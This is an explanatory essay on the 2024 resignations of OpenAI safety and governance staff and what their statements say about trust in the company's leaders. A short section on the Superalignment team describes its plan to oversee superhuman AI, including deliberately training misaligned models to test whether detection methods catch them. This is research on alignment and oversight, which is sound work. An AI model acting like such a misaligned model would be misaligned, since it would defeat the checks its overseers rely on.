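# Lost confidence in AI company leaders as a reason for resigning

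## Who resigned, and what had OpenAI promised?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 from OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. He writes in his profile on the web forum LessWrong that he left the company after losing confidence that it would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most paid work better than people can. Several colleagues left in the same months, some with similar complaints. People leaving other frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have since said much the same.

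A person who resigns over lost confidence has concluded that the company's leaders will probably not act responsibly when it matters. The leaders here are the chief executive and the few executives who choose what the company trains, tests and releases. Kokotajlo doesn't say in his statement why he reached that conclusion. He might have had in mind particular things the leaders did, their character, or financial and competitive pressures that would sway anyone in their place. To judge between these explanations, an outsider needs to know what OpenAI had led its staff and the public to expect.

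### The promises

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founding announcement of 11 December 2015 gave its goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was its research director, and its backers had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that they wanted a leading research institution to exist by then that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release that day, and in that version the founders wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends "as possible".

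The charter came later, in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, quoted the same words to a US Senate subcommittee after leaving the company. To meet this definition, a system has to work largely on its own and do better than people across most of the economy, so winning at chess or passing a bar exam is not enough. The definition also mattered commercially. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, explained that the nonprofit's board could declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, and that outside partners, including Microsoft, would then lose any further right to use its technology. So the period Kokotajlo was worried about is one in which a single company might control a substitute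 for most human labour.

OpenAI also said in the charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Fiduciary duty is the legal term for the loyalty that directors normally owe their company. OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to press other developers to adopt that research. It also promised to work to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

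OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Employees could hold OpenAI to less than the charter's language suggests. The company kept the decision about which rivals counted as value-aligned to itself and left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it. OpenAI also warned in the charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. Anyone who had read that could fairly object to how the company built powerful models and what it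 neglected in the process, but not to its building them.

OpenAI's corporate structure gave its promises some force. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital and kept the nonprofit in control of it. Jacob Hilton, then an employee, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022 that every investor had signed paperwork accepting that the nonprofit's duty to its mission came before profit, and that the partnership might never make a profit. Some staff joined because of this structure. In 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which they argued that the nonprofit structure had been a critical condition of their involvement, The Decoder reported.

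In *Our principles*, a newer statement of OpenAI's intent, Altman (2026) restated the mission but did not define AGI or repeat the promise to stop and assist. He expects instead that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. The people who resigned in 2024 were judging the company by the older text.

### The two teams

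Most of the people discussed here worked on governance or on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Hilton estimated that in 2022 OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities (making the models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy research.

Policy research included a Governance team. According to Hilton's post, the team advised the leadership and worked on strategy for avoiding existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it. Altman and Kokotajlo both read a draft of the post, so it is a fair guide to how the company saw the team at the time. In March 2026, Hilton added a note that many of the post's claims no longer hold.

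Kokotajlo described his work at OpenAI in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. He forecast how AI would develop and wrote scenarios, which was close to predicting how a company would behave as AGI approached. He also drafted strategy papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which he thought might become the basis for regulation, and tried to get colleagues to run experiments on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

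OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find technical ways for people to control AI much smarter than themselves. In the standard method of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This fails once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then using vast amounts of computing power to have it help with the rest of the research.

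The hard part of that plan is building a first automated researcher that people can trust. The team proposed to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024.

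### The firing of Altman and the departures

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board, on which Sutskever sat, removed Altman as chief executive, and OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. By Gizmodo's count, 738 of 770 staff signed a letter asking for his return, and Sutskever signed it too. On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire him. Altman and Bret Taylor then told staff that the new board would consist of Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, which left out Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the end of a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

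The resignations began the month before that review ended.

- 15 February 2024: William Saunders. Saunders had spent three years on the Alignment team and its successor, Superalignment, where he managed four people studying the inner workings of language models.
- 12 April: Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, after about two years at the company.
- 14 May: Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher. She gave notice hours before the news about Sutskever and Leike and made it public on 22 May, as in Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024).
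- 14 May: Ilya Sutskever, cofounder, chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment, whose departure OpenAI (2024) announced itself.
- 14 May: Jan Leike, head of alignment and co-head of Superalignment. He posted only that he had resigned. His reasons followed on 17 May, the day of Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

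Not all five resignations count as cases of lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. Saunders at first answered "no comment" when people asked why he had left. The other three had criticised the company publicly by the end of May.

Gizmodo noticed that Leike's and Saunders's names were missing from a copy of the November letter. That copy had 702 signatures, about three dozen fewer than the final version, so the two may have signed later. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that they already had doubts.

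Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, is a different case because OpenAI dismissed him, reportedly for leaking (Fortune, 2024). It dismissed Pavel Izmailov the same day, 11 April, for the same reported reason. In *OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the breach was technical and harmless, and suspected that OpenAI could have kept both men. He may be right, but a dismissal is evidence of what the leaders thought of an employee and doesn't show whether the employee had stopped trusting them. Anything Aschenbrenner has said about the leaders therefore needs to be weighed separately from his departure.

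Commentators at the time tended to count all the departures together. Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers OpenAI had lost in six months, including Sutskever and the two men who were dismissed. Salib counted Cullen O'Keefe's exit as an alarm bell alongside Leike's, though O'Keefe had left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI and Salib quoted no complaint from him. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, also left later that year. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still called the company "an exciting place for many kinds of work".

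The largest figure for departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. He described those who left as "individually giving up" and said they had not coordinated, but he could not speak to everyone's reasons. His figure includes people who left for any reason. The number who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders is smaller, and nobody has published it.

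### Three kinds of claim

People who resign over their leaders tend to conflate different kinds of accusation. Suppose an engineer has just left an AI company.

Suppose she says, "They released the March model nine days before the safety team finished its tests." This is a conduct claim, a claim that the leaders did or failed to do a particular thing that somebody can check. If it is false, dated test reports and a release log would quickly refute it. They could also show that it is true but harmless, for instance because the unfinished tests concerned a feature the company had switched off.

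Or she says, "Our chief executive tells every listener what that listener wants to hear." This is a claim about a named person's lasting character, and no single document will settle it. One frank conversation does not refute it, since evasive people are sometimes frank. A long record of him giving people unwelcome news against his own interest would be strong evidence against it, especially if the witnesses had nothing to gain by defending him. In practice it is easier to check the incidents she has in mind, because a character claim usually rests on many claims about conduct. If enough of those are false, little evidence for the character claim remains.

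An incentive claim is that money, competition or unchecked power would lead almost anyone in a leader's position to act badly. The engineer might say, "With a rival one month behind and investors waiting, whoever runs this place will cut the tests short." Testimony that the chief executive is honest does not count against this claim, but examples of leaders who ran the full tests and accepted the delay under the same pressure would. One such leader could be an exception, since the claim covers only "almost anyone", but several at different companies would refute it. The claim would also be weaker if the company skipped tests just as often when it had no rival near, because that would suggest the people in charge were the cause.

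The remedies differ too. Leaders can correct an act, and a board can replace a person. But if the incentive claim is true, the replacement will behave the same way, and only changing the position itself, through law or the company's ownership and governance, would help.

Kokotajlo's line, taken alone, is a forecast rather than any of these claims, since it names no act, person or pressure. It predicts how a company will behave at a time that had not arrived when he left, and until that time comes, readers can test only his reasons for the prediction. He gave one in the podcast interview, saying "we're just massively under investing" in the technical work needed to keep control of AGI. A claim about how much OpenAI spent on that work would be about its conduct, and could be factually right or wrong. Whether the amount was too small depends on how hard the problem is, and Kokotajlo and the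 people he worked for may simply have disagreed about that.

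## What exactly did they say about the leaders?

Kokotajlo explained his resignation several times in 2024, and he didn't always doubt the same thing. He first explained it in an email to his team when he left in April. He wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to a New York Times report of 4 June that the NZ Herald reprinted. He used almost the same words in his forum profile, but in the email he also objected to what the company was already doing: "I'm concerned we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions." The lines the newspaper quoted don't single out Altman or any other executive.

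A month later, Kokotajlo did blame the leaders, saying he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer, but it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen". Vox published his remarks on 17 May, the day Leike gave his own reasons, and the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* reproduces them.

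Kokotajlo said under his own name that he had lost trust in the leaders, but the word "ability" doesn't show whether he blamed their character or their incentives. A patient can doubt a surgeon's ability to carry out an operation without thinking the surgeon a liar, since the hospital may allow only half the time the operation needs. Kokotajlo could likewise have been describing careless leaders or careful ones whose investors won't let them slow down.

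Kokotajlo widened the complaint on 4 June, when he and other current and former employees published an open letter. In a statement that the New York Post (2024) printed, he said he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly" and that OpenAI "and others" had bought into moving fast and breaking things. If several companies share that attitude, Altman's personality can't fully explain it. But Kokotajlo didn't say in the statement why they had all adopted it, so he wasn't quite making a claim about incentives either.

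By late August he was telling Fortune that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that he also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks. He said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence on what the company saw fit to publish. Rejected drafts and the correspondence about them could confirm or refute these claims about OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI holds those documents.

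In June 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent, and Saunders told senators that September that it could plausibly come in as little as three years. Both men were therefore predicting how executives they had worked under would behave, since those executives might well still be in charge when AGI arrived.

Kokotajlo was also not free to say everything. He had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, in which departing employees promise not to criticise the company, but The Decoder reported that confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him. He may well have had particular acts in mind that he couldn't describe, so his vague early statements are poor evidence that he had none.

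### Saunders and the words "by themselves"

Saunders took longer to explain his resignation. In May 2024, posting on a forum as William_S, he described his three years of work at OpenAI and gave the date he resigned, but no reason. One reader asked what had made him resign and why he was announcing it now, and another asked about his motivation for posting. He replied "No comment" to the second reader but did not answer the first reader's question about resigning. Business Insider nonetheless reported later that month that he and Kokotajlo had quit "over similar reasons" to the others.

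Saunders began to criticise OpenAI openly in June. He told The New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of "put things out into the world and see what happens". In a podcast interview on 3 July he said "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI", which Tangermann quotes in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. The Inquirer's *Former OpenAI employee* turned this into a claim that Altman was building the Titanic of AI. Saunders didn't name Altman in that sentence, so the change makes his doubt about the company look like a doubt about Altman.

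Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, spoke over the summer, almost entirely off the record, to three people who had left OpenAI since November 2023. In *Scoop*, he summarized their accounts, writing that the company had broken promises and that the three had "lost faith in Altman personally" as well as in its commitment to safety. One of them was Saunders, who agreed in August to let Marcus name him.

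The views Marcus attributes to Saunders by name are less personal. In Marcus's paraphrase, Saunders left because he no longer believed OpenAI would honour its safety commitments. That is close to a claim about conduct, since commitments are usually in writing and people can check whether the company kept them. Saunders worried more that a single person at the top of OpenAI "or elsewhere" could make decisions affecting the whole species, with no law to prevent it and perhaps without consulting the board. He gave the positions of Altman and Anthropic's chief executive as examples, and he was drafting a set of principles for such high-risk decisions. It would be a stretch to conclude from this that Saunders thought Altman dishonest. He may have said so privately, but the only evidence is a summary that covers three people at once.

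Saunders gave his most careful explanation under his own name on 17 September 2024, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI".

The words "by themselves" separate Saunders's statement from Kokotajlo's forecast. They allow that OpenAI might decide responsibly if outsiders had a part in the decision. In his next sentence, Saunders said the public and the scientific community must help decide how "any organization" whose technology puts everyone at significant risk should reduce that risk. He also told the senators that "the incentives to prioritize rapid development apply to the entire industry". This is a claim about incentives, and the remedies he asked for match it: legal protection for whistleblowers, third-party testing before and after release, and an independent oversight body.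 He did not ask for new leaders, which would not have met his objection.

He did criticise OpenAI's conduct on testing and security in the same testimony, and he doubted that the company would be ready in time. A person can believe that the incentives would sway almost any executive and still hold these executives responsible for giving way to them.

Saunders attached the open letter of 4 June to his testimony. The signatories, who included a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind, wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this, which would cover the nonprofit control that OpenAI had based its promises on. They accused no company by name, but asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, set up an anonymous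 way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

Two members of Congress misattributed Kokotajlo's words to the open letter. Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman on 8 August that the employees had announced in the open letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The phrase comes from Kokotajlo's email to his team and does not appear in the open letter. The mistake presented his judgment of OpenAI as one shared by the signatories, some of whom had signed as staff of a rival company.

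### Who accused Altman himself?

Saunders and Kokotajlo came closest to accusing him under their own names in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), which they wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders on 22 August. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to build its AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". The letter supported SB 1047, a state bill that OpenAI had just opposed. The bill required AI developers to publish safety and security protocols and protected employees who reported serious dangers to the state's attorney general.

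Kokotajlo did not mention honesty when he gave his reason for resigning in his email, his forum profile or his remarks to Vox. The two men supported the charge with a list of claims about the company's conduct. They then said that "Sam Altman, our former boss", had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that it was on offer. They wrote that OpenAI's objections to the bill "don't seem in good faith".

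This is still a claim about what Altman did, and readers can compare his public testimony with OpenAI's position on the bill. It is harder to say whether the two conflict. OpenAI's stated objection, which Marcus quotes, was that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, not a patchwork of states. Someone could sincerely believe this while asking Congress for a law. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that Congress had no intention of passing one and that OpenAI knew the federal efforts were no substitute for the bill. Their case for bad faith depends on what OpenAI knew, and they offered no document to prove it.

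Two other passages in the letter help show what kind of doubt they had. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill and then concluded that it was probably beneficial on balance. If, in their view, a competitor in the same race could behave better, the race alone doesn't explain OpenAI's behaviour. Yet they closed by hoping that "with appropriate regulation" OpenAI might still live up to its mission, so they probably didn't think its leaders were beyond correction.

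They also linked OpenAI's present conduct to future risks more explicitly than in the earlier statements, arguing that its past lapses had caused no catastrophe only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. By this reasoning, a minor breach of procedure in 2022 matters because the same habits would be dangerous once such a system existed. The argument will not persuade readers who expect the company to become more careful as the stakes rise, as Kokotajlo himself had once hoped it would.

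The bluntest accusations against Altman came from anonymous sources. In Vox's article of 17 May, which Mowshowitz's blog thezvi reproduces in part, Sigal Samuel cited sources familiar with the company and wrote that "safety-minded employees have lost faith in him". One insider described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". A source, possibly the same person, said that employees had gradually stopped believing OpenAI's statements about its plans and values. According to The Decoder's summary, the article also included accusations that Altman was manipulative and acted against his own public statements on safety.

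The charge of manipulation is the clearest claim about character in these statements, but it is also among the hardest to check. Readers can't tell how many people Samuel spoke to, whether they still worked at the company, or how closely they had dealt with Altman. Samuel's sources had an understandable reason to stay anonymous, since anyone who left and refused the non-disparagement terms risked losing shares worth millions. The Decoder pointed out that pressure from competitors, or a changed view of how soon AGI was feasible, could also explain any neglect of safety.

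Kokotajlo's only complaint about Altman's dealings with him personally was milder. In 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and in the newspaper's paraphrase, Altman "claimed to agree" but little changed. Altman may have been evasive, or he may have agreed in principle but had other priorities. None of the people discussed here called Altman a liar in the statements they made under their own names.

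### Leike, Krueger and a milder farewell

In his thread of 17 May, Leike wrote that he and OpenAI's leadership had long disagreed about the company's "core priorities" and had now come to a breaking point. He did not say he had lost trust in them, and people can disagree about priorities while each believes the other is honest and competent. Readers still often count him among those who lost trust. Salib, for example, wrote in Lawfare that "like Leike", Kokotajlo had publicly said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership.

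He did make claims about conduct, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", the computing power its research needed. He also wrote that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society among the neglected subjects. Mowshowitz summarised Leike as saying that OpenAI had broken its pledge of compute to the team, but Leike mentioned the shortage, not the pledge. A team member who spoke anonymously to TechCrunch made the allegation about the pledge.

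Leike was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there", a forecast about whether the work would be finished in time. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them and believed they could bring about the change in culture. Mowshowitz noticed that Leike never mentioned Altman, and read the thread as a very polite way of saying that the situation was dire. That may be right, since Leike might have been holding back for legal reasons, and it was unclear at the time whether an exit agreement bound him. But it is a guess about what Leike left out, and what he actually said is a different kind of statement from Kokotajlo's.

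In her thread of 22 May, Krueger said even less about individuals. In the passages that Business Insider quoted, she called for improvement in decision-making processes, accountability, transparency, documentation, policy enforcement and "the care with which we use our own technology". She also wanted more done about the effects on inequality, rights and the environment, and warned against misreading such concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". These are conduct claims in outline, since each implies that OpenAI was doing something badly, but she gave no example that anyone could check.

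She also wrote that she shared the concerns of Sutskever and Leike. Sutskever's farewell was friendly and only Leike had published any concerns by then, so she was presumably referring to his concerns about priorities and resources. Her only remark about how the powerful behave was that "tech companies in general" can weaken their critics by dividing them. According to The Mainstream, she wrote that she admired and adored her teammates and thanked her manager, Miles Brundage, for his mentorship. She could have felt this way about her colleagues and still doubted the company's leaders, but she did not describe her concerns as doubts about them.

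Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left in late 2024, was even more restrained. Brundage's departure had prompted hers. According to Futurism, she wrote in a farewell message on the company's internal chat that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year". She could have felt that way and still expected the leaders to behave responsibly.

### The statements side by side

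In the table, "forecast" marks a prediction for which the speaker gave no reason.

| Statement, in order of date | Whom or what the speaker doubts | Kind of claim | Present or time of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, forum profile, April | The company | Forecast | AGI |
| Kokotajlo, email to his team, April | The company | Forecast, with a loose conduct claim about rushing | Both |
| Kokotajlo to Vox, 17 May | The leaders as a group | Forecast, about their ability | AGI |
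| Anonymous insiders in Vox, 17 May | Altman, and the company's word | Character | Present |
| Leike, thread, 17 May | The company's priorities | Conduct | Present, and readiness for the next models |
| Krueger, thread, 22 May | The company's processes | Conduct, without instances | Present |
| Kokotajlo, press statement, 4 June | The company "and others" | Forecast, with a loose conduct claim | Both |
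| Open letter by current and former staff, 4 June | Any AI company acting alone | Incentive | Present, because of later risks |
| Saunders, podcast, 3 July | The company | Forecast, by way of a metaphor | Future |
| Three leavers, summarised by Marcus, August | Altman, and the company's commitment to safety | Character and conduct | Present |
| Saunders, interview with Marcus, August | The company's word, and any chief executive with unchecked power | Conduct and incentive | Both |
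| Saunders and Kokotajlo, letter on SB 1047, 22 August | The company, with Altman named for one reversal | Conduct, including honesty | Present, as evidence about the future |
| Kokotajlo to Fortune, August | The company | Conduct, and a forecast that it is unready | Both |
| Saunders, Senate testimony, 17 September | Any company acting alone, OpenAI first | Incentive, with conduct claims in support | AGI |
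| Campbell, farewell message, late 2024 | The company's direction | None stated | Present |

The claims about incentives are clearest in the open letter and the Senate testimony, both of which were requests for new rules or safeguards. The audience may explain this, since a person asking legislators for a law has good reason to stress problems a law can fix rather than a chief executive's character, which a senator can do little about. Saunders may have believed all along that incentives were a problem, or he may have chosen the part of his view that suited senators. The first explanation is more likely, because he voiced the same worry about unchecked power in his interview with Marcus a few weeks earlier, when he was not addressing legislators.

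### What Altman and Brockman answered

Altman replied to Leike on the day of the thread. According to CNN, he said he was sad to see Leike go and wrote "he's right we have a lot more to do", adding that OpenAI was committed to doing it. He promised a longer post, which came the next day, 18 May, signed by him and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders.

They did not dispute any fact Leike had stated. They began with OpenAI's record, saying that it had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before that was popular, and helped develop ways to test AI systems for catastrophic dangers. They described the work that went into releasing GPT-4, then the company's main model, and later improvements to its behaviour and to the monitoring of abuse. They also pointed to the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI had adopted in 2023 to make its safety work more systematic.

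The rest was about the future. Altman and Brockman expected models to start taking actions on users' behalf, and thought making this safe would need "an enormous amount of foundational work". They mentioned scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. This was close to the core of what Leike's team had been studying. They did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

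Mowshowitz found no new information in this and no answer to Leike's concerns. That is a little harsh. Leike had complained that products came before safety, and they did at least reply that OpenAI would accept release delays. The commitment is weak, because they didn't define the safety bar or say who would decide whether a model had met it. They also agreed with Leike that the future would be harder than the past and that safety work had to grow to match. They restated the security and monitoring aims he had accused the company of neglecting.

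They wrote nothing about compute, including whether the Superalignment team had been short of it or had received the fifth that OpenAI pledged. They also didn't describe the long disagreement over priorities or explain what would happen to the team's research. A spokesperson had told CNN that OpenAI had begun dissolving the team weeks earlier and was moving its members into other research groups, which would help the company reach the same goals. The writer Timothy Lee, who isn't worried about existential risk himself, wanted Altman to say whether he still thought AI was dangerous, whether he thought the team had taken the wrong approach, and whether its resources would go to some new effort. The joint post answers the first question by acknowledging "serious risks", but it doesn't answer the other two.

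Altman and Brockman didn't mention trust when they replied to Leike, who hadn't mentioned it either. By then, Kokotajlo's remark about losing trust in the leadership had been public for a day. When he and the other signatories published their open letter in June, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told The New York Times that the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and that employees had ways to express their concerns, including an anonymous hotline. This meets part of the signatories' request, a channel for warnings, but doesn't address Kokotajlo's doubt about what the leaders would do with a warning.

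## How does lost confidence become a reason to leave?

An anonymous hotline is useful to employees who expect someone to act on their reports, and that expectation is a kind of trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, even if you can't monitor or control them.

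Trust in this sense is a forecast by someone who will be harmed if it is wrong. A customer who keeps her savings in a bank is trusting it, while an economist with no money there can only predict that it will survive. Employees of a frontier AI company are more like the customer, because they have put years of work into systems that the leaders will control, and they will suffer along with everyone else if the leaders handle those systems badly.

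Predicting someone's behavior is different from trusting them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. The staff can predict this, so they keep bad news to themselves.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In the model, a person's trustworthiness has three parts. Ability is the skill to get results in a particular field. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

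Kokotajlo explicitly mentioned ability in his remarks to Vox. Because ability is specific to a field, he could have thought Altman was superb at raising money and launching products and still doubted that Altman could manage AGI. Mayer and colleagues make the same point when they answer "Do you trust them?" with "trust them to do what?"

Most of the other complaints were about integrity. In the model, one sign of integrity is that a person's actions match their words. Saunders questioned OpenAI's integrity when he said he no longer believed it would honour its safety commitments, and the anonymous insiders who called Altman manipulative questioned his. Leike's complaint about priorities also concerns integrity, though less obviously. A leader who always openly puts products first is consistent, but under the model's definition he lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle,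 so Leike could have stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders without thinking that anyone had lied to him.

Benevolence is harder to apply, because in the model it means goodwill towards one particular person, and AGI would affect everybody. The nearest equivalent is the leaders' concern for the public when money is at stake. The June 2024 open letter came closest to questioning that concern when it said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

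Claims about incentives also change whom employees blame. Mayer and colleagues noticed that employees stop questioning a middle manager's integrity once they learn that a bad decision came from above. Pressure from investors and competitors can excuse a chief executive in a similar way, though less fully, since a chief executive has more room to refuse. But the excuse doesn't restore trust, because an employee who believes that investors will force the chief executive to make bad decisions has little more reason to rely on him than if she thought he was dishonest.

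In the model, people act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. An employee can therefore resign without thinking any worse of the leaders than she did a year earlier. If she comes to believe that AGI is three years away instead of twenty, the same confidence in them may no longer be enough. People also differ in how readily they trust others, which may be one reason colleagues who watched the same events at OpenAI reached different conclusions.

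There is some evidence that people revise their opinion of distant leaders because of fairly small things. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in their top managers for 14 months. Trust rose when the company introduced an appraisal system that staff found more acceptable, seemingly because it improved their views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. We can't tell from the study whether the revised opinion is a good guide to how those leaders would behave in a crisis.

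### How confidence can fall without a decisive act

People usually find out whether their trust was justified. A manager who gives an employee an important account will know within months how it went, and will trust the employee more or less the next time. Nobody can yet check a forecast of how a company's leaders will handle AGI, and by the time anyone can, it may be too late to act on the result.

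So employees have to go by smaller signs, such as whether leaders keep promises, accept delays and listen to unwelcome advice. A sign is informative only if responsible and irresponsible leaders would behave differently. A speech about safety is almost useless as evidence, because both kinds of leader would give it. A broken promise is better evidence, but still uncertain, because leaders may become more careful as the stakes rise or less careful as pressure grows.

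The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI. An employee starts out 80 per cent confident, or at odds of 4 to 1, that her company's leaders will act responsibly when AGI arrives. The leaders then break four promises. She thinks responsible leaders break such promises half as often as irresponsible ones, so each broken promise halves the odds.

| Promises broken | Odds that the leaders are responsible | Her confidence |
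|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Four | 1 to 4 | 20% |

No single promise lowers her confidence by more than 17 percentage points, and a fair-minded colleague might find an innocent explanation for any of them, so she couldn't point to one as her reason for leaving.

She should halve the odds four times only if each broken promise is separate evidence. If one budget crisis led to all four, she learns less from the others once she knows about the first. If the four together count as only two independent ones, she should halve the odds twice and stop at even odds, or 50 per cent, which leaves her unsure about the leaders. Halving four times would take her to 20 per cent, and she would have lost confidence in them. The difference comes entirely from what she thinks caused the broken promises, and she may be badly placed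 to judge that, because the leaders know their reasons and she often doesn't.

The promises leaders kept also count as evidence. Suppose responsible leaders break one promise in five and irresponsible leaders break two in five. Each kept promise then raises the odds that the leaders are responsible by a third, and after four kept and four broken promises, her confidence in them would be about 44 per cent. An employee who remembers only the broken promises will have too little confidence in the leaders.

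Trust can reasonably collapse "bit by bit" in this way, as the insider quoted by The Decoder said. The insider's comparison with falling dominoes is slightly misleading because dominoes knock each other over. Taken literally, it describes failures with a shared cause, which should count for less than independent ones.

People can lose confidence gradually, but they either resign or stay, so the last event before a resignation may look too small to explain it. The largest event may also come well before the resignation. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his worries about OpenAI's culture began before the board fired Altman in November 2023. He said the removal of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sort of sealed the deal", yet he stayed for about five more months.

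### The argument for leaving

Losing confidence in the leaders isn't enough to make resigning the right thing to do. A doctor may distrust her hospital's managers and stay because the patients need her. To get from doubt to resignation, an AI researcher needs something like this argument:

1. My work helps only if the company's leaders use it well.
2. They probably will not.
3. I cannot change that from inside.
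4. I can do more good elsewhere.

The conclusion is that I should leave. None of the people who left OpenAI laid out this whole argument, but several stated parts of it.

Some safety work helps a company no matter who leads it. A researcher who publishes a way to catch deceptive models helps every company that reads the paper. Goldman pointed out that people working on AGI safety had also found some of the best ways to stop existing models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. Preventing these misuses also makes the models easier to sell, so the same research can strengthen a company whose leaders the researcher distrusts.

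Governance work depends more heavily on the company's leaders. Kokotajlo described a 2022 plan in which OpenAI and other companies would study the long-term risks of AGI and voluntarily commit to act if models crossed dangerous thresholds. Legislators could then use the results as a template. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. That opposition came four months after he left, so it can't have been his reason for leaving. But it shows how little such research achieves if the company later opposes the laws the research was meant to inspire.

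The word "probably" in the argument also matters, because the employee in the example still gives the leaders a one-in-five chance of acting responsibly. If her work would make a great difference in that case and do little harm otherwise, she has a good reason to stay. Her reason to leave is stronger if irresponsible leaders would use her work to develop AI faster or to reassure regulators.

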